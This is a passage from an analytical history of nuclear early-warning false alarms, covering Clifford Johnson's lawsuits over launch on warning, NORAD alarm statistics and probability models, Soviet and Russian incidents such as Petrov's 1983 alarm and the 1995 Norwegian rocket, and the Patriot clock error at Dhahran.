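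The delegation argument depends on the difference between taking advice and giving away a decision. Suppose NORAD's commander reports high confidence in a massive attack and the president has four minutes to respond. The president cannot inspect the sensor data or find out whether the computers are running a test. He can accept or reject the commander's judgment, but he has hardly any independent grounds for either. Johnson could argue that the commander had made the real decision. The government could respond that a president who is free to refuse has still decided, and that presidents rely on experts in every emergency.

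The human safeguards that officials cited in defense of the warning system were mostly these same subordinates. Duty officers and commanders could stop a false warning without taking any authority from the president. The situation is different if their confidence in a warning leaves the president no practical choice but to launch. The two situations become harder to tell apart as the available time gets shorter.

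According to documents that the National Security Archive later published, Presidents Eisenhower and Lyndon Johnson gave senior commanders limited authority to use nuclear weapons on their own. This delegation was still secret when Clifford Johnson sued. In September 1964 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, described the authority as covering threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as approaching bombers or submarines about to fire. The documents would have helped Clifford Johnson show that delegation was more than a theoretical worry. They would also have helped the government, because they show that presidents of both parties treated limited delegation as lawful and kept it well short of an attack on Soviet territory.

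Johnson lost in the district court and appealed. Justia's *1988 Ninth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law* dates the decision in *Johnson v. Weinberger* to 27 June 1988. This was almost certainly the second suit, since the court had disposed of the first in 1985. Judge Beezer, who wrote the opinion, described the case as a challenge to "the implementation of United States strategic defense policy", so Johnson was now challenging a policy in operation.

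He appears to have lost this appeal as well, because the United States kept its ability to launch on warning. In May 2000 George W. Bush, then a candidate for president, called the capability for a "quick launch within minutes of warning" an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation", according to the National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning* (2001). By then a politician could speak openly of a capability that had been too uncertain for a court to consider in 1985. Johnson kept writing about the subject, and the RISKS Forum's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computers and Related Systems* (1989) includes his message on upgrades to the missile launch computers.

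Neither suit produced a finding on whether the computers were reliable. The first ended before the government answered the complaint. The only recorded judge's view of the computers was that they were fallible, which the Pentagon also admitted.

### Other cases and later arguments

Courts were more willing to hear narrower complaints about nuclear weapons. In the Environmental Law Reporter's *Lamm v. Weinberger* (1987), a federal appeal court held that the political question doctrine did not prevent review of the Air Force's MX missile basing plans under environmental law. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in the Environmental Law Reporter's *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988), a case about radio towers meant to carry military messages during a nuclear war, three months before it decided Johnson's second appeal. The court accepted that people living near the towers had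 standing and found no political question because they were not challenging defense policy in general.

Those plaintiffs still did not get a ruling on nuclear war. The court held that the Air Force did not have to study the environmental effects of such a war before building the towers. People could sue over the paperwork for a particular site, but they could not use those suits to raise the danger of an accidental launch.

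Johnson had few allies even among those who thought presidents had too much power over nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an arms control group, argued in *Presidential First Use Is Unlawful* (1984) that a president needed the agreement of Congress to use nuclear weapons first, but accepted that a president had to be able to retaliate promptly and alone. When FAS (1984) promoted a congressional veto over first use that November, it expressly excluded launch on warning from the proposal.

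This was a sensible way to win support, but it depended on the warning being true. A launch in response to a false warning would be a first use of nuclear weapons, even if the president believed it to be retaliation. Johnson's definition covered this case, but the FAS proposal did not. The argument about first use still outlasted Johnson's. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *President Isn’t Empowered to Use Nukes First* (August 1988) made it without relying on computer error, and lawyers were still discussing presidential control decades later. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) counts more than 500 American ballistic missiles on continual alert, with over 1,000 warheads, and describes the president's power over them as almost complete.

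The political question doctrine has remained a major obstacle in court. The Marshall Islands, a former site of American nuclear tests, sued to make the United States negotiate on disarmament under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A federal judge in California dismissed the case both for lack of standing and as a political question, Courthouse News reported. The D.C. Circuit (2010) dealt with the 1998 American missile strike on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. In a separate suit, another appeals court had ruled that the owners' claim for $50 million in compensation was also a political question.

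## How likely false alarms are to coincide in a crisis

Clifford Johnson's lawyer told the Ninth Circuit that American sensors received thousands of false alerts a year. At that rate, independent checks would have had to stop several a day. If serious false alarms came only once or twice a year, two would rarely coincide, and officials had good reason to trust the checks. The dispute over how much protection the checks gave therefore depends partly on what NORAD was counting.

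### What NORAD counted

Of the 3,703 routine Missile Display Conferences, 1,544 took place in 1979 and 2,159 in the first six months of 1980. Hart and Goldwater attributed all of them to sensors detecting something physical or to changes in the sensors' position or settings. The total therefore measures how sensitive the sensors were and how often operators adjusted them.

Over the same 18 months, officers held another 147 display conferences because sensors had detected a possible threat to North America. Errors by computers and communications equipment were a separate category. NORAD kept no records of these errors before June 1980, so the figure of "two or three times a year" was only its spokesmen's estimate.

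*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, contains a longer series that NORAD supplied.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
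| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold, but this is poor evidence that the system was getting worse. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive new sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs' criteria for calling a conference. The zeros in the last column after 1980 are also ambiguous. By 1985, if a sensor site could not confirm a launch, NORAD's commander would probably look for a fault before calling a Threat Assessment Conference, so a failure like those of 1979 and 1980 might never appear in that column.

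Marsh treated all six Threat Assessment Conferences as false alarms and wrote that the sensor sites had shown no sign of a launch in any of them. Hart and Goldwater's list contradicts her in at least two cases. Sensors had detected a falling rocket body in October 1979 and, in March 1980, Soviet training missiles, one of which seemed to threaten an unusual area.

The table does not separate satellite alarms from radar alarms or show how long they lasted. Anyone calculating how often both kinds of sensor would give false alarms at the same time has to assume those figures.

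### When two alarms overlap

Suppose that satellites give *a* false alarms a year, each lasting *s* years, and that radars give *b* a year, each lasting *t* years. Take one satellite alarm that begins at noon. A radar alarm will overlap it if it begins less than *t* before noon, and so is still running, or less than *s* after noon. This window has a length of *s* + *t*, so on average *b*(*s* + *t*) radar alarms begin in it. There are *a* such windows a year, which makes the yearly number of overlaps

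*r* = *ab*(*s* + *t*).

The formula assumes that alarms of each kind arrive at a steady rate and that neither kind makes the other more likely.

If every alarm lasts five minutes, *s* + *t* is ten minutes, or 10/525,600 of a year. If each kind of sensor gives 200 alarms a year, *r* is about 0.76, or roughly one overlap every 16 months. If each gives 2 a year, *r* is about 0.00008, or one overlap in 13,000 years. Two hundred alarms a year is similar to the yearly number of possible-threat conferences in the early 1980s, and two a year is similar to the number of Threat Assessment Conferences in the years that had any. Reducing both alarm rates a hundredfold reduces the overlaps ten-thousandfold, so people could draw very different conclusions from the same table, depending on which column they used.

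Marsh used the last column, counting six serious false alarms in six years, or one a year, and assumed that they occurred independently. For a mistaken launch, two would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the shortest time in which she thought the United States could carry out a launch order. For alarms that looked like ICBMs, she calculated that the second would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of this is 27/525,600, or about 0.000051, which gives an average wait of 19,467 years. She considered this a minimum because some pairs of alarms would come from the same kind of sensor, and because both alarms would also have to indicate roughly the same launch and impact areas.

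This wait applied to what Marsh called launch under attack, which required two kinds of sensor to confirm the attack before a launch. Almost all the safety in her calculation comes from requiring the second kind. Under launch on warning, which she defined as requiring only one, the minimum wait fell to one year, though the president would still have to act on a low-confidence report.

But confirmation from a second sensor takes time. In Marsh's example of a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight, radar confirmation would arrive between five and a half and nine and a half minutes after launch. If carrying out a launch order took three minutes, the president would have about two and a half minutes to decide at best, and no time at worst. Marsh acknowledged that a president might have to decide without the second sensor. Her reassuring figures depended on that confirmation, and a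 submarine attack would leave the least time for it.

### Causes that reach both sensors

If common causes set off both kinds of sensor, or falsely make both appear to have gone off, *c* times a year, the total rate of coincidence becomes *ab*(*s* + *t*) + *c*. In the illustration with two alarms a year on each stream, one such event per century would make *c* equal to 0.01, about 130 times the rate of overlap by chance. The estimate of one overlap in 13,000 years would hold only if common causes were much rarer than that. Even showing that they were no more frequent would take almost 40,000 years of records under the 3/*T* bound.

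Several kinds of fault in the warning system could each have caused more than one false alarm at once. A fault at NORAD could corrupt BMEWS reports for all the other command posts even if the radars had worked properly. The false numbers of June 1980 differed from post to post. A fault that sent every post the same plausible numbers would have been harder to recognize, even with direct data from the satellites and Pave Paws.

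A single test or training launch could also cause false alarms from both kinds of sensor, because both would correctly detect the rocket and officers might misread it as an attack.

A crisis could also weaken the requirement for two sensors. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning other information about whether an attack was likely. Any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a severe crisis, strategic intelligence might already count as one of the two, so a single false alarm from either satellites or radars could be enough to reach that assessment.

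If so, the relevant rate would be roughly *a* + *b* instead of *ab*(*s* + *t*). With the illustrative two alarms a year on each stream, the chance of a false high-confidence warning during a 30-day crisis would rise from about 1 in 160,000 to about 28 percent. Blair also wrote that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because it feared sabotage. Officers and the president could still have disbelieved a high-confidence warning, but Marsh's figure of 19,467 years would not apply.

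### Four models of accidental war

Bernard Bereanu published a model in 1983 that treated the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as one machine with four parts. In the model, as Marsh described it, an alarm in the American warning system automatically launched American missiles, which triggered the Soviet warning system and then the launch of Soviet missiles. Bereanu expected computers to take over more and more of the decisions. Marsh objected that people judged the data at every step, and that separate computers handled warning and launch.

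Her objection is convincing for the system of 1983. Real American missiles would almost certainly set off Soviet warnings, so the model's result depends mostly on how often an American false alarm leads to an American launch. If people prevented, for illustration, 999 of every 1,000 false alarms from leading to a launch, the rate of war in such a model would fall a thousandfold. Bereanu's model is more useful as an argument against removing those people from the launch decision.

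Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey instead compared the time needed to resolve an alarm with the time available to leaders. In a 1984 paper, they used a computer simulation and queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting times) and assumed that war would follow if an alarm lasted too long. Marsh complained that they counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and treated retaliation as automatic.

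The political scientist Michael Wallace joined them for a later version. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning. They also cited evidence that both superpowers expected a serious crisis to force them into that policy. Using NORAD's data, they found that under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 percent of the time during a lengthy crisis. This figure is not the probability of war, and they did not estimate how often such crises would happen.

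The risk from false alarms in a crisis depends heavily on how much time leaders have to resolve them. If alarms take *y* minutes to resolve on average and resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that one lasts longer than *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*). At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 21 possible-threat conferences. Suppose, for illustration, that *y* is 3.5 minutes. If leaders have 20 minutes, as they might with an apparent ICBM, the chance that at least one of the 21 alarms lasts longer than that is about 7 percent. If they have three minutes, as they might with an apparent submarine missile, at least one almost certainly will. Marsh's complaint about definitions also applies here, since only six of about a thousand possible threats between 1977 and 1983 led to a Threat Assessment Conference.

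Sennott returned to the subject in the essay "Overlapping False Alarms: Reason for Concern?" According to Barrett and colleagues, its model, like the one published with Wallace, treated an alarm left unresolved during a crisis as equal in seriousness to one that had reached a Threat Assessment Conference. Such a conference normally followed confirmation by a second kind of sensor, so under this assumption one long alarm can have the same effect as two overlapping ones. The assumption is reasonable if Blair was right about NORAD's rules, but otherwise it probably exaggerates the danger.

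Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) combined these ideas in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* using a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Nuclear engineers also use this method. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the method can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened and reveal paths to it that people might overlook, though he sees significant challenges in applying it to nuclear deterrence.

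The main inputs for false alarms came from very few events.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | Most likely 2 percent a year, at most 6 percent | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year in each country | NORAD's figures for 1977–83 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences | None or two a year in each country | The same figures |
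| Chance that leaders launch on a false alarm that reaches them in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100 percent | No known cases |
| The same chance in calm times | 33 percent on average | One known case, in Russia in 1995, with no launch |

The computer drew 10,000 sets of values from these ranges. The average risk of a launch on false indications was 2 percent a year and the median 0.9 percent, with 90 percent of the results between 0.02 and 7 percent. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

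The model's inputs for leaders' decisions mostly reflect ignorance. The model derives an average one-in-three chance of a Russian launch next time from a single Russian decision not to launch. If leaders never launch in calm times, the average risk falls by half. Forty years without such a war hardly narrow the range, because by the 3/*T* bound they rule out only rates above about 7.5 percent a year. The model also assumes that Soviet and Russian warning systems worked much like the American one. Podvig (2025) describes the record of nuclear incidents as sparse and drawn mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

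Barrett and colleagues gave more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values. In their model, moving both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts cut the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, because leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm. Reducing the number of false alarms helped less than one might expect, because each past alarm that had not reached the president counted as evidence that people would stop the next one, so fewer alarms also meant less evidence that the safeguards worked.

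### What an alert means in a crisis

An officer looking at an alert needs to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on the rate of false alerts and on how likely an attack was before the alert came. Bayes' theorem combines the two. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alert on 0.2 percent of days without an attack.

Suppose that in calm times the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million. A billion such days would include 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and about 2 million false alerts. The chance that any given alert signaled a real attack would be about 0.05 percent. If the chance of an attack rose to 1 percent a day in a crisis, 10,000 such days would include 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 20 false alerts. The chance that an alert was real would then be about 83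 percent.

The officers of June 1980 were therefore right to doubt their screens partly because the world was calm. In a crisis, officers would be right to take an alert more seriously, but even on these assumptions about one alert in six would be false. The 1 percent daily chance of attack would itself be a guess by people under great strain. If the true chance were 0.01 percent, an alert would mean an attack only about 5 percent of the time. If the crisis instead made false alerts ten times as common, the chance that an alert was real would fall from 83 percent to 33 percent.

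If a second sensor, equally good and fully independent, gave an alert on the same day, the probability of an attack in calm times would rise from 0.05 percent to about 20 percent, so both alerts would probably still be false. In the crisis, it would rise from 83 percent to more than 99.9 percent. But if anything that set off one sensor always set off the other, the second alert would add no information. A president who believed the sensors were independent would then be almost certain of an attack when the probability was still 83 percent.

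## What warning failures disclosed since the Cold War show

The estimates of how often false alarms might coincide relied mostly on American records that ended in 1983. Soviet incidents disclosed later, and failures since then, allow a partial test of the predictions made by each side of the debate.

| Question | Critics | Officials and other defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | New errors would come from circumstances that designers had not imagined | False messages would continue, but repairs would prevent the known kinds |
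| Human correction | It had worked in calm times and might fail in a crisis | People and independent sensors would catch the errors |
| Time | Launch on warning would leave too little time to find a mistake | Officers had recognized each error within minutes |
| Spread between countries | An alert on one side could set off an alert on the other | Precautions were reversible, and nobody had seen a Soviet response in 1980 |

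Both sides expected more errors, so new ones alone cannot settle the argument. A better test would be a believable false warning during a crisis, with little time to check it and the other country watching. No known incident clearly meets all those conditions. Researchers also disagree about which incidents were close calls, as Chatham House (2022), a British research institute, noted.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

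Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a computer at Serpukhov-15, the command center for the Soviet early warning satellites, reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes it had reported five launches in all and given the warning its highest reliability rating. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told the command center above his that the alarm was false, though he later said he had put the odds of that at 50/50.

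Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* traces the alarm to sunlight. Soviet satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. This was meant to reduce false alarms from bright clouds and snow. That night the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected an unusual amount of sunlight toward the sensor. The system had entered service only the previous December, so it may never have operated under this alignment before.

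The error resembles the 1960 case in which the rising moon triggered a false alarm from the Thule radar, and it fits Borning's view that only long use exposes what designers have overlooked. The designers had considered reflected light but missed a case. Soviet investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The Soviet Union then apparently put satellites into a different orbit to get a second view of the missile fields.

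Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened, and he thought a surprise attack unlikely even in that tense autumn. Accounts differ on whether he could also rely on visual evidence. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), operators could watch the satellite picture, which did not confirm a launch. Chatham House writes that bad weather prevented a visual check. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile article from a Russian think tank, points out that Petrov changed his story about whether the rules let him use the operators' reports.

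The accounts also disagree on a more important point, which is whether Petrov's superiors knew about the alert before he gave his assessment. In Forden's account, Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, and Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, gives the same account. Podvig thinks the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain as far as the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment followed. In that case, his superiors already had the warning, and Petrov was advising them on whether to believe it.

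Podvig also doubts that the alarm could have led to war. In a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he wrote that at least three higher command centers would have assessed the alarm, and that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning. In peacetime its missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order. If leaders believed a warning, they would first send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order, and then wait for sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if it detected explosions and had lost contact with the leadership.

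On this account, the worst mistake the General Staff could have made that night was to raise readiness. Chatham House, by contrast, writes that the alarm could very easily have ended in nuclear war. That claim is hard to defend, because Chatham House also believes that the Soviet posture was launch under attack, as opposed to launch on warning.

The evidence on all sides is thin. The incident stayed secret until Yuri Votintsev, a retired Soviet commander, described it in the early 1990s. One semi-official history places it in July. Podvig's account of the launch procedure rests largely on memoirs and interviews. General Vasily Lata, whom PIR Center consulted, said the satellites were still being tested and played no part in launch decisions, but Podvig dates their formal acceptance to December 1982.

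Three and a half weeks earlier, Soviet officers had failed to correct a different error. On 1 September a Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace near the path of an American reconnaissance plane, and radar operators confused the two. The fighter pilot who followed the airliner reported flashing lights, but this did not alarm officers on the ground. He shot the airliner down on their orders, killing all 269 people aboard. Air defense officers could shoot down an aircraft without the long sequence of steps that a nuclear launch required, so the cases are not equivalent. But the shootdown is evidence against assuming that people will generally catch a sensor's mistake when tensions are high.

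The nearest known approach to the chain of alerts that Bracken had feared came that November, though it was started by a NATO exercise and not a computer error. The exercise, Able Archer 83, rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. After the first evening, Soviet forces began to raise their readiness in earnest. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer, recommended that American forces not respond in kind, and his commander, General Minter, took the advice.

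Meanwhile, the American system for detecting preparations for war had raised no alarm. Perroots blamed a distribution fault that kept intelligence reports from the people who most needed them. Chatham House points out that standard procedure called for alerting senior American and NATO officials to the Soviet moves, and that doing so might have led to a standoff. Escalation therefore stopped because two officers chose restraint, and perhaps also because a warning system did not work. Much of the record is still secret.

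### Less familiar Soviet errors

Podvig describes several other Soviet errors that the critics of the 1980s could not have known about. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the live computer in training mode to show a senior party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors, and the training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The command center of the early warning army canceled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

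In January 1978 a Soviet radar in the Far East let simulated attack data into the live warning system. In March 1979 the Soviet system processed the path of an American missile, which operators used for calibration, as if it were real. Neither error started the procedure for a retaliatory launch. NORAD let simulated attack data into its own live system in November 1979. Secrecy had prevented the Americans from learning from the Soviet mistake of 1978.

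Another malfunction, in the mid-1970s, sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces. One of them, a division, put its unit on alert. The rest recognized the order as an error and ignored it. A failure rate of about one in 30 is tolerable when an order only raises readiness, but it would be disastrous for an order to fire. Firing, however, would have required further authorization.

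Podvig (2005), in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, observed that the Americans had good satellite data to check the false display against in November 1979, while Soviet operators more often stopped an error because they distrusted their equipment. He concluded that a serious malfunction might be more dangerous in the American system, since people who trust their sensors may be less likely to question them. Borenstein had the same fear about making NATO's command computers easier to use. With so few cases this is only a hypothesis, but it complicates the officials' defense, which counts both better equipment and human doubt as safeguards.

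### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket, much larger than any launched from the site before, flew toward the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometers. A Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk detected it, and to the operators it looked like an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Even a single missile was reason to worry, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack.

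On 21 December, Norway's foreign ministry had sent letters to neighboring countries, including Russia, giving the launch site, the areas where the rocket would come down, and a launch period of almost four weeks. The letter to Russia probably never reached the people at the radar. The radar had correctly detected a real rocket, so better hardware would not have helped. Operators in New Jersey had made a similar mistake in October 1962, when they had no notice of a passing satellite.

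People still disagree about how far the warning went. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the radar operators alerted a general on duty, who decided to send the warning to the highest levels. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time. He said he had used it to confer with the defense minister and the generals, and that together they had followed the rocket's path from beginning to end.

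Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) presents both Western and Russian accounts of the incident. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control advocate, believed that senior officers had advised Yeltsin to launch. Most of the Russian accounts are less alarming. Nikolai Sokov, a former diplomat, wrote that the warning activated the briefcase automatically but that the alert ended within minutes and reportedly never reached the crews at missile bases. One Russian newspaper said the crisis lasted about half an hour.

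*If It's Broke, Don't Fix It*, from the Stanford research center CISAC, takes a middle position, that the alarm did reach Yeltsin, but only after the military had identified the rocket. Podvig has moved closer to the skeptics. In February 2005 he wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. By 2020 he thought it had probably stopped at the command center of the early warning army, and he rated the danger at three out of ten.

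Podvig finds it plausible that aides staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the day after the launch. There were motives for this, since the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's reputation as a military power and the services that ran the warning system were resisting a takeover by the missile forces. The alarming version rests mainly on Yeltsin's statement, and he had reasons to exaggerate. But the calmer version relies largely on what informed people told Podvig and others, because the Russian government has never officially released the details.

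Independent sensors gave only partial protection. Russian satellites covered the American missile fields around the clock, and Forden is fairly confident that Yeltsin's display would have shown no mass attack. He still describes Russia as briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack. Podvig points out that the Soviet-built satellites could not detect submarine launches. They could therefore show that there was no large attack from American silos, but not that the one missile worrying the radar operators hadn't come from a submarine.

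The United States later promoted a joint center in Moscow where each country could see the other's warning data. Podvig thought it would probably have helped in 1995 but might not help in a serious crisis, when each government would have reasons to doubt the other's data. Forden agreed, arguing that Russia would never believe the United States would share signs of its own attack.

### Failures of communication and public alerting

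Three later incidents sometimes appear on lists of nuclear close calls, but none involved a false attack report from military sensors or warning computers.

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for about 45 minutes. The underground control centers in a squadron take turns querying the missiles over a shared network. One center began transmitting out of turn and disrupted the others, which the Air Force later blamed on a badly installed circuit card. Crews restored contact by taking equipment off the network and restarting it. The Air Force said an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles. One part thus disrupted several supposed backups, as Perrow would have expected. The failure was in control, not warning, and it ended without a wider alert. In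 a crisis, officers might have wondered whether it was sabotage, as they had wondered about an attack when SAC lost contact with NORAD in 1961.

A civilian agency issued the false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. During a drill, a state emergency officer sent a message to phones across the islands warning of an incoming ballistic missile and stating that it was not a drill. The Federal Communications Commission found that the drill recording included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill." The officer said he had believed the attack was real. The military confirmed within minutes that there was no missile, but the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones because it had not prepared for a false alert. Three days later, the Japanese broadcaster NHK mistakenly reported a North Korean launch and corrected itself in about five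 minutes.

Nuclear forces did not act on the Hawaii message, which their own sensors contradicted. But a trained officer mistook a drill for an attack, after a year of North Korean missile tests had made an attack easier to imagine, and the system let him send the message without a second person's approval. This is the best documented of these cases because the investigation was public and detailed.

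On 12 December 2020, loudspeakers at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, warned people to take cover from a missile attack. The all-clear came within minutes. The base said its command post had received notice of a real missile launch, which officers then judged to be part of a training exercise and no threat to the area. A Russian submarine had test-fired four missiles from the Pacific toward northern Russia that day, and reporters connected the two events. If they were right, the sensors worked, and the mistake was treating a distant test as a local danger. The Air Force has said little about why the warning went out.

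On 9 March 2022, an Indian crew accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, which is also a nuclear power. The missile carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked it and did not retaliate. India acknowledged the accident two days later and eventually dismissed three officers. The incident was an accidental launch rather than a warning failure, but it is relevant to the fear of escalation because Pakistani officers waited even though their sensors had correctly detected an apparent attack. Relations between the two countries were relatively calm at the time.

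### Forty-six years without an accidental nuclear war

The two sides still interpret the record in opposite ways. An opinion article in Warrior Maven, a military news outlet, cites Hart and Goldwater's report to argue that claims of a near miss in 1980 are greatly exaggerated. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* treats the long list of incidents as evidence of continuing danger.

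The critics were right that errors would keep taking unexpected forms, such as reflected sunlight and an undelivered letter. The record so far supports the officials' view that people would catch the errors, since no known false warning of a missile attack has led anyone to fire missiles in return. But most of those warnings came outside an acute crisis. Wright notes that American and Soviet relations were not especially tense in November 1979 and became much worse within months, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The alerts of June 1980 came at that more hostile time, though not during a military confrontation between the two countries. The New Jersey radar's false report came during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet alarm of September 1983 came in another very tense period, but the first involved one missile and the second five, not hundreds.

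The Soviet evidence also suggests a safeguard that neither side in the debate had emphasized when describing the Soviet Union. If Podvig is right, Soviet leaders had poor warning computers but followed a procedure that did not depend on them, which is close to the policy Borning wanted for both countries. It would also mean that the Soviet false alarms did not test what would happen under launch on warning, which critics feared most.

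The Russian procedure may have changed. Russia's published 2020 doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles have been launched against it or its allies. A 2024 revision extended this to a massive attack by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording may serve mainly to keep opponents uncertain, but he thinks a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. He also considers hostility between Washington and Moscow the most intense since the Cuban missile crisis.

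Secrecy hides many small errors that people handled without trouble, and disclosing them would help the officials' case. It may also hide some that ended well only by luck, which would weaken it. Petrov thought the Soviet authorities had reason not to decorate him, because doing so would have required them to blame the system's designers. Hiding an error to protect designers also prevents other operators from learning about it.

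Survivorship bias also makes the record hard to interpret. Seven false warnings illustrate the problem: the Soviet errors of 1978 and March 1979, the three American alerts of 1979 and 1980, and the alarms of 1983 and 1995. If each had carried a 25 percent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war all seven times would have been about 13 percent. At a 1 percent chance each, it would have been about 93 percent. In either case, historians who survived would find seven errors that people had corrected.

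Survival favors the lower figure because it was about seven times as likely under that figure. But if a war would have left nobody to study the record, anyone able to study it would find a record without a war, and some philosophers argue that such a record is then no evidence of safety. Others reject that reasoning, and a nuclear war would probably have left some historians alive. Seven cases are also few, and by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound, they rule out only a chance of war above about 35 percent per false warning.

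The longer record, 46 years without an accidental nuclear war from 1980 to 2026, is also less informative than it seems. Dividing 3 by 46 gives an upper bound of about 6.5 percent a year, assuming a constant rate. The true rate could be far lower, but a rate just below this bound would mean an almost even chance of an accidental war within ten years. At 2 percent a year, the average in the model by Barrett and colleagues, the chance of 46 years without such a war would be about 40 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be about 96 percent, so the record only modestly favors the lower rate.

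The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because both sides of the debate expected the danger to be greatest in a crisis. Suppose those 46 years included 60 days of severe crisis. Sixty days without an accidental war would rule out only rates above 5 percent a day, and at that rate a 30-day crisis would end in war about 78 percent of the time. Nobody thinks the danger is that high, but the grounds for a lower estimate have to come from knowledge of procedures, sensors and people. RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

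## What later missile defense and software practice show

No warning system has ever had to detect a large nuclear attack, but missile defenses have been used against smaller, conventional attacks since 1991. Their record partly tests the claim that nobody could ever trust missile defense software.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriots, the Army's mobile air defense missiles, was guarding the air base there but did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

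When the radar detected something like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would appear next and searched only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as a third does in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. Each tenth counted lost about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the loss had grown to about 0.34 seconds.

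| Hours running | Error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in meters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target fell outside the gate. The error did not cancel out when the computer subtracted one time from another. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel later explained that programmers had improved the conversion in only some parts of the program, so the two times carried different errors.

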